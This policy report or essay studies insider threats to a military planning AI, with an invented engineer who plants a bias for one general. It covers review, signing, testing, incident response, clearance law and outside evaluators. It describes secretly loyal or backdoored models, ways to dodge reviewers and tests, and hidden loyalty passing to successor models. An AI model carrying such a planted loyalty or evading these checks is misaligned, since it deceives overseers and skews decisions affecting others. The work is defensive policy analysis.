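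A firm could at least measure how often its reviewers catch harmful changes by planting some itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this method, called "canary testing", for the software that filters training data, in which staff plant samples known to be harmful and check that the filter catches them. If reviewers knew that a few planted changes would pass through each month, they would read more carefully, and the firm could replace the invented 50 percent in the table with a measured figure. That figure would probably be too high for a skilled opponent, who could write changes that are harder to detect than the testers' own.

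### Letting the author choose the reviewer

The calculation above also assumes that reviewers are assigned at random, but on many software teams engineers choose a colleague to review their changes. If two of the AI firm's 40 fine-tuners were working for the same foreign service, each could approve the other's changes, and the 1 in 2,500 figure would no longer apply.

An engineer who chooses his own reviewer can gain from it even without an accomplice. Suppose half his colleagues notice 90 percent of harmful changes and the other half, who are busy or trusting, notice 10 percent. After two years on the team, he knows which are which. By asking a trusting colleague to review the change as a favour, he raises his chance of success to 90 percent, compared with about 50 percent if the reviewer were picked at random.

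The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues repeats federal guidance that organisations should consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. If the reviewer is drawn at random from the other 39 fine-tuners, the engineer would get a particular accomplice about once in 39 submissions. The system has to draw the name after he submits, and it should log any change he withdraws after seeing the name. Otherwise he can keep resubmitting until his accomplice is drawn. In a team of 12 the odds are 1 in 11, so a small team would do better to borrow reviewers from outside, if it can find some with the right clearance.

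A randomly assigned reviewer may know less about the change than the colleague the author would have asked, and so may notice less. For the most sensitive changes, a sensible compromise is to pick one reviewer at random from those who understand the subject.

These rules fail if one engineer can supply both approvals. Snowden obtained colleagues' credentials by asking for them, and somebody bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can act alone. Emergencies create pressure for exceptions, because one person on duty has to be able to act if a chatbot starts abusing its users at three in the morning. A firm could let that person restore the last approved version alone while still requiring two people for anything new.

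### Dividing the work and protecting the record

Separation of duties goes further than review, because it gives different stages of the work to different people. The engineer who writes the planning model's examples would not run the training, design the tests or release the result. He could still plant a bias, but he could not delete the test that might reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar division for the teams that filter training data, so that no insider understands the entire filter. They admit that the filters may get worse if their builders cannot see the whole, and that the few people who can see it become more powerful.

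Signing protects code and data after someone has approved them. The firm computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a cryptographic key. Before training starts, the computers check that the code and data still match the signed hashes. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and signed code to run on the machines that hold a firm's most capable models, and would forbid engineers to write code there interactively. Such a rule could have stopped Lu, who put his own code on a live server.

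Signing protects approved work from later changes, but it does not guarantee that the work was good. If a reviewer approved the engineer's 12 examples, signing would protect those too. Signing also works less well during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne would like firms to be able to repeat a training run exactly, so that an auditor could check whether the declared data produces the declared model. Currently, the same data and code can produce slightly different weights each time, which makes it hard to rule out tampering.

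Engineers should not be able to alter or delete the logs of their own actions. Lu deleted encrypted data on the day he had to return his laptop. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing logs where nobody can alter an entry once it is written, and recording every change, filter and deletion applied to the training data. The administrators of the training computers should not control the log storage, because they are among the people who could change a model. Saving a model's full state at every training step would give investigators much more evidence, but the volume of data would be enormous, and nobody has yet found a practical way to do it.

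### Testing the model before release

Independent testers can look for the effects of a harmful change in the data without having to recognise the change itself. Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to authorise a model's release. They also want a check that the version delivered is the one that passed testing, and a log of who approved it and which tests it went through.

For the planning model, testers could write close contests between two commands and randomly assign one to the general. A fair model would then choose him about half the time. If the altered model chose him 60 percent of the time, testers would need about 200 contests to have an 80 percent chance of telling this from luck. If it chose him 52 percent of the time, they would need about 4,900. A computer can generate and run that many overnight, so testers could detect even a slight preference. The test would also catch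 a bias that nobody had planted.

The method works because the testers know what to look for. A planning model could favour only a limited number of commanders, so the testers can check every one. Testers of a general-purpose model face a far longer list, as Lamerton and Roger's auditors did. An engineer who knew the tests might make the model favour a commander only in situations they don't cover, so the testers should keep the details to themselves and report to someone other than the engineer's manager.

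Banerjee and Aarne think testing a model's answers is not enough for national security. They want examiners to study the weights as well, since this can often reveal backdoors that questioning misses. An integrator that uses a commercial model only through the supplier's servers cannot study the weights, so the armed forces would have to ask for that access in the contract.

### When AI agents write the changes

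All these controls rest on the assumption that a person wrote the change and that another person can read it. The first part is already out of date at some firms. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from major technology companies that AI wrote 25 to 30 percent of their new code. The share at some AI firms is now much higher. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025.

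Agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Suppose each of the 40 fine-tuners used to submit five changes a week and each review took half an hour, so the team spent 100 hours a week on review. With agents, each fine-tuner submits 25 changes a week, and equally careful review would take 500 hours. If the team still spends 100, each change gets six minutes. If that reduces the share of harmful changes that reviewers notice to 10 percent, the risk in the earlier calculation would rise to about 1 in 2,800, which is hardly better than having no review.

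The engineer who submits a change may not have read it either. An engineer with a clean record may ask an agent for 400 examples, skim ten and submit them all, and a colleague with an equally clean record may approve them in six minutes. Two vetted people have then signed off on a file without knowing what is in it. Using an agent also gives the engineer in the planning case an excuse. If somebody finds the 12 examples, he can say the agent wrote them, which might be true.

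Some of the rules on insiders do not cover AI agents. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that most government frameworks describe an insider as "a person", and that the manual for cleared contractors uses the word "personnel". It recommends that agencies test AI models with access to sensitive systems before use, monitor them continuously and block harmful actions. Martin and Mercer would define an insider as any trusted "entity" that could betray that trust. A model has no finances or family for an adjudicator to investigate, but testers can expose it to the same temptation many times, which they cannot do with an engineer.

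A compromised agent could also do more harm than a compromised colleague, because the whole team may be using it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a model with a hidden loyalty could pass that loyalty to its successor through the training data it generates. They recommend recording which model produced each training example.

Thiergart and colleagues try to contain the problem without giving up the speed. Their draft allows experiments written by AI to run without full human review, but only in isolated environments away from the most capable models. Code that touches those models must be tested and signed. This separation is harder to maintain for data, because if an agent's experiment yields a promising set of examples, someone will want to train the real model on it. A person should read the set before it is used that way.

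Human reviewers may skim or go easy on a colleague, so an automated reviewer could help by reading all 400 examples, counting how often each commander wins and flagging the general's lead. But a model may overlook faults in its own work, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can design code to mislead AI reviewers. The instructions that engineers give their agents are also useful evidence, if the firm keeps them. An engineer who asked an agent to make the general win more often would have left a written request, which he did not have to do when he wrote the examples himself.

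Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. The planning model's integrator could likewise have a second company's model review every change before a person does. The integrator's engineers could then spend their limited hours on the few changes that affect who gets the aircraft.

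## Acting on a suspicion about an engineer

Suppose a colleague on the planning model's team reports that an engineer wrote a reward rule that slightly favours the general's requests. The engineer may have done this by mistake or on purpose, and whoever receives the report has to act before knowing which.

### From the report to a decision

The insider threat program starts with triage, and many reports should end at this stage. Program staff confirm that the engineer's account made the change, look for a task that explains it, and ask a specialist from outside his team to read the rule.

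If doubts remain, staff should copy the records before anybody speaks to the engineer. They need the history of the rule, his training examples, his instructions to AI agents and the logs. They also need the saved versions of the model, which the team might otherwise delete to free storage. Someone should note who made each copy and who has held it since, because a court may later ask whether anyone altered it.

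The team must next decide whether to suspend the engineer's access or leave it in place and watch him. The FBI investigated Hanssen for about three months before arresting him, and caught him leaving a package of classified documents for Russian intelligence. But an engineer under watch could alter the model again. The team could let him keep submitting changes and divert them to a copy that nobody will release. This would gather evidence without adding to the harm, but his colleagues would have to keep the diversion secret from someone they see every day.

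Investigators should secure the records before interviewing an engineer, because the interview would show a guilty one what they know. An innocent engineer can use the interview to explain himself, perhaps by producing the test result that led him to write the suspicious rule.

If the evidence points to a foreign intelligence service, the employer should refer the case to the FBI, which leads espionage investigations inside the United States. After the Hanssen case, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that criminal prosecutors be fully involved once suspicion focuses on one person. If the engineer seems to have been doing a favour for an American general, counterintelligence officers may not be interested, and the employer might have to turn to an agency's inspector general.

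If the engineer holds a clearance, the agency can suspend it while an adjudicator weighs the evidence against the thirteen adjudicative guidelines. The engineer's options for responding depend on the employer.

### What the engineer can contest

DCSA's *Appeal an Investigation Decision* explains that the Department of Defense handles contractors' employees under one executive order and its own staff under another. The law firm Tully Rinckey and FEDweek both describe the main steps in pieces titled *Security Clearances Adjudication Process for DoD Contractors vs Military and Civilian Employees*. The table adds an uncleared engineer for comparison.

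| | Contractor's employee | Government employee or service member | Uncleared engineer at an AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes | Yes | If the firm chooses |
| Time to answer | 20 days | Usually 30 to 60 days | Whatever the firm allows |
| Hearing before a judge | Available before the decision | Only after denial or revocation | None, unless he sues |
| Who decides | An administrative judge | An appeals board, on a judge's recommendation | The firm |

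A contractor's employee who loses a hearing can go to a three-member appeal board, but the board accepts no new evidence, according to *DOHA Hearings*, a guide to these cases. Government staff can also appeal if the department refuses to assign them to sensitive duties, according to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Personal Appearance Program*. This matters for an engineer whose job is sensitive but involves no secrets. Intelligence agencies are stricter, and ClearanceJobs reports that their employees and contractors usually learn of a revocation only after it has happened.

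A hearing would test the engineer's reliability, but the argument would probably be mostly about the reward rule. He could call an expert to say that the rule was ordinary, the government could call another to disagree, and the judge would have to choose between them. Because any remaining doubt counts against the clearance holder, he could lose his clearance over a rule written in good faith if nobody managed to explain it.

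The uncleared engineer has none of these protections. Most private employment in the United States is "at will", so a firm can generally dismiss someone on suspicion alone, as long as the reason is not unlawful, such as national origin. The firm can act within the hour, which is good for security but hard on an innocent engineer. A quiet dismissal also leaves no entry in a clearance database, so a guilty engineer could be tuning a model for another military supplier a few months later.

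### The investigation of Brian Kelley

Brian Kelley was an undercover CIA officer and one of the agency's best spy-catchers. He broke the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow, but the case collapsed after Hanssen warned the Russians. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley recalled that only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, and that investigators eliminated everyone but him as the source of the warning.

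After Aldrich Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI began looking for a second mole and focused on Kelley because of the Bloch leak, according to The Washington Times (2011). The inspector general later called the initial focus on Kelley understandable.

Agents secretly searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and followed him around the clock. They invented a case as a pretext for giving him a polygraph test, which he passed. An FBI agent posing as a Russian then came to his door and offered to get him out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, investigators took both the passed test and the report as proof that he was a brilliant spy. Russian agents operated in a park near Kelley's house and even closer to Hanssen's. Investigators found a map of the park that Kelley had drawn for jogging, and thought it marked the places where he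 left documents.

In August 1999 investigators confronted Kelley at CIA headquarters. The agency suspended him with pay, and he spent the next year and a half at home. Moustakas said the investigators told Kelley's family, friends and colleagues that he was a Russian agent.

CBS News reported that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed him. Some senior FBI managers also had serious doubts, but the bureau's 70-page report to the Justice Department contained none. In its search for the mole, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000. Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent, suggested in February 1999 that the mole might be inside the bureau. He says officials told him they were 99.9 percent sure there was no spy there.

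Poor records helped protect the FBI from suspicion. When it learned in 1986 that Moscow had arrested two of its best sources, it formed a task force to find out how they had been exposed. The task force could not establish which FBI employees had access to the two cases, so it investigated none of them, and in 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau. A later joint team listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations but made no comparable list for the FBI. Investigators could repeat this mistake in an AI supply chain if the AI firm logs every change and the labelling subcontractor logs almost nothing, because they will tend to focus on the people named in the logs.

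The mole hunters eventually offered money in Moscow for information they hoped would convict Kelley. They obtained a Russian intelligence file containing a recording of the spy. The voice was not Kelley's, and some of the team argued that he must have used an intermediary. Then someone recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that the search never stopped. This is a stronger defense of suspecting Kelley than of spending years investigating him. Hanssen found the case on the FBI's computers in the spring of 1999, learned Kelley's name within a day, and resumed spying that summer. Meanwhile, the CIA had sent home Kelley, one of its best spy-catchers.

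### Judging a suspect on a small team

On a small AI team, the few people most likely to be suspected may also be the only ones competent to judge the work. Suppose three members of a cleared team of 12 understand the planning model's reward rules. If the employer suspends one of them over a suspicious rule, the team loses a third of the people who understand the rules, and investigators have to ask the other two whether his work was sound. One may be his friend, and the other may have written the rule using a borrowed account.

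The inspector general recommended written procedures for removing anyone who might be a suspect from work on an espionage investigation. On an AI team, that means bringing in an outside specialist and keeping the case files where team members cannot read them. Investigators should also list everyone who could have made the change before they focus on one person. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can create single points of failure. An employer that trains a second person for each critical job can suspend someone without leaving the job unfilled, and will be under less pressure to ignore a report just before a release.

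Kelley's case also suggests that investigators should write down in advance which results would count in a suspect's favour. If passing and failing a test both count as evidence of guilt, the test is pointless. But tests for planted preferences may be too weak to clear anyone. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that the engineer planted a preference, and that their test never flags a clean model. If the test detects 30 percent of planted preferences, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7 percent. If it detects 90 percent, the chance falls to about 1 percent. With the weaker test, investigators may have to conclude that they don't know whether the engineer planted a preference, and the employer could move him to other work on full pay instead of treating him as guilty.

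### Tracing what the engineer touched

Suspending the engineer leaves the planning model as it is, so the employer has to investigate the model separately:

- Which models, data sets, reward rules and tests did he touch, and which later versions used them?
- Does a version from before he had access still exist?
- Can the team restore that version, or retrain the current one without his work?
- Who can order a deployed model out of service?

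An engineer under suspicion may have affected models they never worked on. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue insider could influence later generations of models through the synthetic data, training environments or AI evaluators used to build them. For example, the engineer could have written a test that was used to approve a new version.

The following timeline is invented. The engineer has access for 18 months, during which the team releases three versions.

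| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer joins. Version 0, already finished, is in service |
| 5 | Version 1 enters service, trained partly on his examples |
| 8 | He changes the reward rule |
| 11 | Version 2, made by training version 1 further, enters service |
| 17 | Version 3 enters service. It starts from a new pretrained model but uses his reward rule, some of his examples and others written by versions 1 and 2 |
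| 18 | A colleague reports the rule, and the employer suspends his access |

Version 1 needs review even though it predates the reported change, which was made in month 8. The engineer had worked on that version for five months, and one suspicious change is a reason to look for others. Only version 0 is certainly free of his work.

Suppose version 3 of a model learned from 12,000 examples, of which the engineer wrote 1,500 and the two earlier versions wrote 4,000. Deleting only his examples would remove about 13 percent of the data. Deleting everything that might carry his influence would remove 5,500 examples, or 46 percent. The team would then have to replace many of them before it could retrain the model, which might take two months.

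The headquarters could restore version 0 the same day if the team had kept it and it still worked with the current software. It would have no information on aircraft or units that had arrived in the past 18 months, so staff officers would have to check its drafts closely. They could also keep version 3 for routine work and settle close contests themselves until the retrained model was ready.

The plans that the model has already drafted need checking too. At 20 a month, it would have drafted 260 since version 1 entered service, including 140 since version 2, the first release after the known change. Officers could start with those 140. They could not undo tanker flights already flown, but they could correct next year's fuel budget if it relied on the skewed plans. The damage from other models would be much greater. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, a company finds after nine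 months that its coding agent is compromised, and everyone has to treat all the software updated in that time as unsafe.

#### Who can withdraw the model

An employer should need less evidence to withdraw a model than to punish an engineer. Punishment can end an engineer's career, but the headquarters can return a model to service if the suspicion proves wrong. Withdrawing a model can still slow planning, which is particularly harmful during a war, so somebody senior has to weigh that risk against the risk of biased plans.

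Gekker and colleagues want incident plans to specify in advance who may take disruptive steps such as freezing fine-tuning or disabling an application. They also distinguish between the supplier, which can restore or retrain a model, and the organisation using it, which can disconnect it. For the planning model, the two would have to act together. Under the June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security, a supplier that found the altered rule might need the government's permission before installing version 0. The contract should name an official, other than the general whom the model favours, who can give that permission at any hour.

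### What federal guidance covers

In its AI Action Plan, the White House tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry on including AI in incident response. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented NIST's early plans in *AI Incident Management*. They proposed separate guidance for attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, and for harm from misuse or malfunction.

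Their working definition of an attack covers anything that endangers a system's integrity "without lawful authority". That plainly includes an outsider who poisons training data, but the engineer's employer had authorised him to change reward rules, so his lawyers could argue that the definition doesn't cover what he did. A clearer definition would include authorised users who secretly use their access for a purpose their employer has not approved.

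The definition comes from a playbook by CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. NIST revised its general incident response guide in 2025, and Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, discussed how the guide might change to cover AI. NIST also planned to finish separate security guidelines for predictive and agentic AI by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

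Neither NIST's plans nor CISA's playbook requires a supplier to trace a suspect's work through later versions or to withdraw a model, though a contract or the military's own rules could. Gekker and colleagues judge that existing response frameworks mostly do not cover attacks on a model's integrity.

Industry has begun to produce its own material. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A headquarters could use such an exercise to find out who would switch off its planning model and whether anyone had kept version 0.

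## When the allegiance is to those who control the vetting

So far, the engineer in the planning case has acted without his superiors' knowledge. Suppose instead that he is following orders. A senior defence official who backs the general might tell the head of the tuning team to make the model favour the general, and the head might pass the order on to the engineer. Or an executive at the AI firm might give the order, hoping that the general will support the next contract.

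An adjudicator would have to decide whether this engineer is loyal to the United States, but much of the evidence would come from his superiors, who would truthfully call him dependable. If insider threat analysts noticed the changed reward rule, they would find an assigned task that explained it and a manager's approval. If a colleague reported the rule, the report might go to the person who ordered it.

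### Who has a reason to look

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about testing models. The bodies best placed to test them for the government, such as the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or to the company that built the model, but no incentive to look for loyalty to the officials they work for.

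Those officials also have power over the companies because they award contracts, license chip exports, enforce antitrust law and decide which products agencies may buy. A company that depends on an official will try to guess what he wants, so he might never have to ask for a favour. The Foundation for American Innovation compares this with the Biden White House's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought the pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

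A company that resists the government can lose the government's business. In September 2026 a divided federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Lyskawa, 2026, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Other suppliers will have noticed the result, although the dispute was not about a hidden allegiance and nobody has shown that any administration has asked for one.

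The argument is strongest when the beneficiary is the president or someone close to him. It is weaker for a two-star general, because his rivals and superiors also work in the executive branch and would want to investigate why he keeps getting the tankers. A new administration would have good reason to look for loyalty to the previous one, although the military might have replaced the model by then.

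Company leaders have similar advantages within their firms. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee counts senior technical staff as well as executives among these insiders. They can reach the training systems, get around monitoring and use versions of the firm's models that refuse nothing. He also expects their jobs to be among the last that AI takes over, so they would still be there once AI could do most of the work of planting an allegiance. Banerjee and Aarne still rank insiders behind nation-states, though there are no confirmed cases to test that ranking.

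### Why courts rarely review clearance decisions

An engineer who refused such an order could lose his clearance, and a court might decline to review the reasons. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which FindLaw reproduces. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington state that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because he had been convicted of assault and illegal gun possession, had not disclosed earlier convictions, and had a history of drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him.

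Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether Egan could feasibly move to a nonsensitive post. The board could not decide whether the Navy was right to deny the clearance.

The majority reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about whether someone might compromise sensitive information, and that the board lacked the expertise to make such predictions. It added that no one has a right to a clearance, and that doubtful decisions should err on the side of denial. It also said that the president's power over access to secrets comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

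Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the case began as a question about what Congress intended in a statute. He argues that the Court strayed from that question, and that officials now cite the decision to claim almost unchecked power. Mondaq's *Security-Clearance Decisions And Employment Claims In The Space And Defense Sectors* likewise stresses that Congress had not clearly authorised the board to review clearances. On that reading, Congress could authorise such review.

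Some lower courts have read *Egan* more broadly. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, and then dismissed him. Lee said the real reasons were his race, national origin and lawful speech. Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that *Egan* barred review even of Lee's constitutional claims (*An opinion was released in case 20-5221, Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*). An engineer who said he had lost his clearance for refusing to plant an allegiance could expect the government to cite that ruling.

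### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of people including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and the former Republican congresswoman Liz Cheney, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The list also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers from the intelligence agencies. The stated reason was that their access to secrets was no longer in the national interest.

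Zaid sued, and his lawyer later told the D.C. Circuit that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, and that the president had made the decision before any agency looked at his case (Law & Crime, *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*). In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the clearance, calling the revocation "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers" (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). The government complied but left open the possibility of revoking it again for new reasons (Foretek, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*, 2026).

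On appeal, the Justice Department argued that the Constitution gives the executive control over access to national security secrets, and that judges may not second-guess its decisions (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026)). The court heard the case in May 2026, together with a dispute over orders against four law firms that had opposed the president or employed people who had. The department's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, accepted that, under his argument, a future Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represents Republicans. He said the remedies would be impeachment, elections or new legislation (Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). He took the same view of a revocation based on race, or on a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek's *DOJ Asserts Broad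 Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (2026)).

Paul Clement, a former solicitor general who represented the law firms, replied that the orders stated a retaliatory motive, so the judges did not have to guess at one. Judge Neomi Rao raised the government's best argument, suggesting that a president may surely refuse clearances to people who support Hezbollah, and that a court reviewing a refusal based on party would have to decide which kinds of distrust are legitimate. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that by 19 November 2026 Clement was still speaking of a possible divided ruling and a further appeal to the Supreme Court.

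Employees have had more success holding agencies to their own procedures. In July 2026 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled for intelligence officers whom the government wanted to dismiss for working on diversity programs. It held that the officers could seek reassignment and appeal even when the order to dismiss them came "from the top" (Law & Crime, *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*). In November all but one of the circuit's judges voted against rehearing the case (Varona, 2026, *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*). The case did not concern clearances, but a contractor's engineer could use the same reasoning to demand the hearing he is due under the rules, though he might still lose at that hearing.

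Polygraph tests have caused a related dispute. The FBI said in April 2025 that it was using them to find out who was leaking information. In July The New York Times reported that examiners had asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. Former agents objected that employees owe loyalty to the Constitution, not the director. An agency has a legitimate interest in finding leakers, but criticism of its director is not a leak. An engineer who had to answer such questions each year would learn that his job depended on pleasing his superiors, one of whom might later ask him to change a reward rule.

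### What loyalty screening found after 1947

The federal government has screened its employees for political loyalty before. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations throughout the civil service. Loyalty boards could count membership in a group on the Attorney General's list, or "sympathetic association" with one, as evidence of disloyalty. Many of the accused never learned who had informed on them.

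Historians estimate that the government screened more than five million workers between 1947 and 1956, of whom about 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. The boards exposed hardly any spies. Soviet agents had worked in Washington, but investigators identified them mainly through defectors and decrypted Soviet cables, much as a source outside the FBI led the bureau to Hanssen.

President Eisenhower replaced Truman's program in 1953 with Executive Order 10450, which extended the test from loyalty to general reliability. The *Egan* majority relied on that order's rule that a clearance must be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Agencies also used the order to remove thousands of gay men and lesbians, whom they considered vulnerable to blackmail. As late as 1990, in *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office*, a federal appeals court upheld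 the Department of Defense's practice of investigating gay applicants more closely. The court quoted *Egan* on the "broad discretion" of the responsible agency, according to an excerpt published by the legal research company Alexi. In 1995, an executive order barred agencies from denying clearances solely on the basis of sexual orientation.

The early programs looked for allegiance to a foreign power but mostly removed people whose politics or private lives officials distrusted. A test of loyalty to current leaders would probably be worse at catching an allegiance planted on those leaders' orders. An engineer who would do whatever the leaders asked could pass easily, while one who openly disagreed with them might fail. Over several years, such a test could remove the people on the tuning team who are most likely to refuse such orders.

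### Oaths, inspectors and refusals on a small team

Federal employees and military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, not a general or a president. The oath gives an engineer a reason to refuse an improper order, and some would. But engineers at commercial AI firms generally swear no such oath, and even a civil servant must first recognise that an order is improper. "Give more weight to the commander's priorities" sounds like an ordinary instruction, and a headquarters may lawfully decide that one command comes first. It is wrong to hide that preference from the other commands, but the engineer may not know it is hidden if his manager handles all contact with them.

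Inspectors general can examine an agency's records and interview its staff, but the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the one at the Department of Defense. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Congress is harder for the executive to control, because its members need no clearance to receive secrets, although their staff do. But members would first have to learn that a problem existed. If the department had described the planning model's program to only a few of them, those members might hear that the model saved staff time and have no reason to ask about reward rules.

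An engineer can also refuse the order and report it. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in reprisal for a proper report, and Congress has extended protection against reprisals to intelligence contractors since the Snowden case. But a complaint normally goes first to the agency's own inspector general, and after *Egan* the engineer cannot count on a court to review the revocation. He may also need a lawyer with a clearance before he can discuss what he has seen. The Knight Institute, which supports Zaid, argues that retaliatory revocations make it harder for people in national security cases to find lawyers. If the official who gave the order could end the lawyer's access too, many engineers would not report the order.

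The most reassuring reply is that a plot needs several skilled people, any of whom might talk. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* makes this point about attackers who want one model to pass an allegiance on to the next. As long as AI can do only part of that work, the plot still involves too many people who might report it. As an invented example, suppose that each person who knows about an order has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and that a protected channel would raise this to 10 percent.

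| People who know | Chance that someone reports it within a year | The same, with a protected channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |

Secrecy helps the person who gives the order, because he can choose the three engineers and tell them that discussing their work with anyone else would be a crime. They may not even need to understand what the work is for. If one engineer writes the training examples, another adjusts the reward rule and a third chooses the tests, each could think his own part was routine. Separation of duties, which limits what an engineer can do alone, would then help a manager hide the purpose from all of them.

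Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a warning about unaccountable executives, also weakens the argument from numbers. The company's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A number of engineers and managers knew, yet the software stayed in use for years, until outside researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road. Forethought argues that advanced AI will make leaders even less dependent on other people, because AI systems loyal to them could replace the staff whose support they would otherwise need. If one engineer and a set of AI agents could tune the planning model, the first row of the table would apply.

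### Auditors and reporting channels outside the chain of command

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, either within GAO or as a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, check whether they favour particular officials, and report to Congress. The table compares this proposal with some alternatives.

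| Remedy | Main strength | How a superior could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator at GAO | Answers to Congress | Refuse its staff access to classified models |
| Evaluator at an independent agency | Could have power to order changes | Have the president dismiss its head |
| Experts appointed by a court | Judges have life tenure | Argue that nobody has standing to sue |
| Outside researchers | Can start now, on commercial models | Keep the military version from them |
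| Protected reporting channel | Draws on people who saw the change | Find and punish the person who reported it |

Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may remove the heads of independent agencies at will. An independent agency has therefore become less attractive. The president cannot remove the head of GAO, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give that official executive powers. GAO could therefore report that the planning model favoured the general, but could not order the model out of service. Congress or the department would have to act on the report.

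Courts would probably intervene too late. Someone has to sue and show that the model harmed them, and a commander who lost a tanker to a rival is unlikely to do that.

The evaluator's access matters as much as its independence. Auditors who can only question a model may miss a planted loyalty, as they did in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. The Foundation for American Innovation describes another experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data. For a classified model, the evaluator's staff would need clearances, which the executive controls. The law that created the evaluator would have to specify who clears its staff and what happens if an agency refuses. A president might challenge that law, citing the passage in *Egan* on his constitutional powers. Kambli's argument helps Congress, since he named new legislation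 as one of the proper remedies for abuse.

The evaluator would also have to choose which possible beneficiaries to test for. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority beneficiaries at about 25, counting senior officials in adversary states, the United States and its allies, as well as AI company leaders. Technical insiders would add between 500 and 2,000 more, though even the longer list might omit the planning model's general. If the test for each person wrongly found favouritism 5 percent of the time, a list of 25 would produce about one false alarm and a list of 2,000 about 100.

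A report from an engineer would narrow the search. If he told the evaluator that his manager had asked for changes that helped a particular general, its staff could write thousands of contests involving that general and examine the training data from the month of the request. He would not have to copy anything, so he could avoid triggering the monitoring software or breaking the laws on disclosure. The reporting channel would need staff who could lawfully hear classified details, and it would have to keep his identity from his employer and agency. His identity would be hard to hide on a team of three, so the evaluator could also test models at random, so that a visit would not by itself suggest that he had reported something.

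Engineers without clearances need protection too, because an executive can dismiss them at will. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI company employees who report security flaws or violations of the law. It would help an engineer only if he recognised what he had seen. A planted preference might look like an ordinary product decision, so firms would have to tell engineers which instructions about favouring people they should report.

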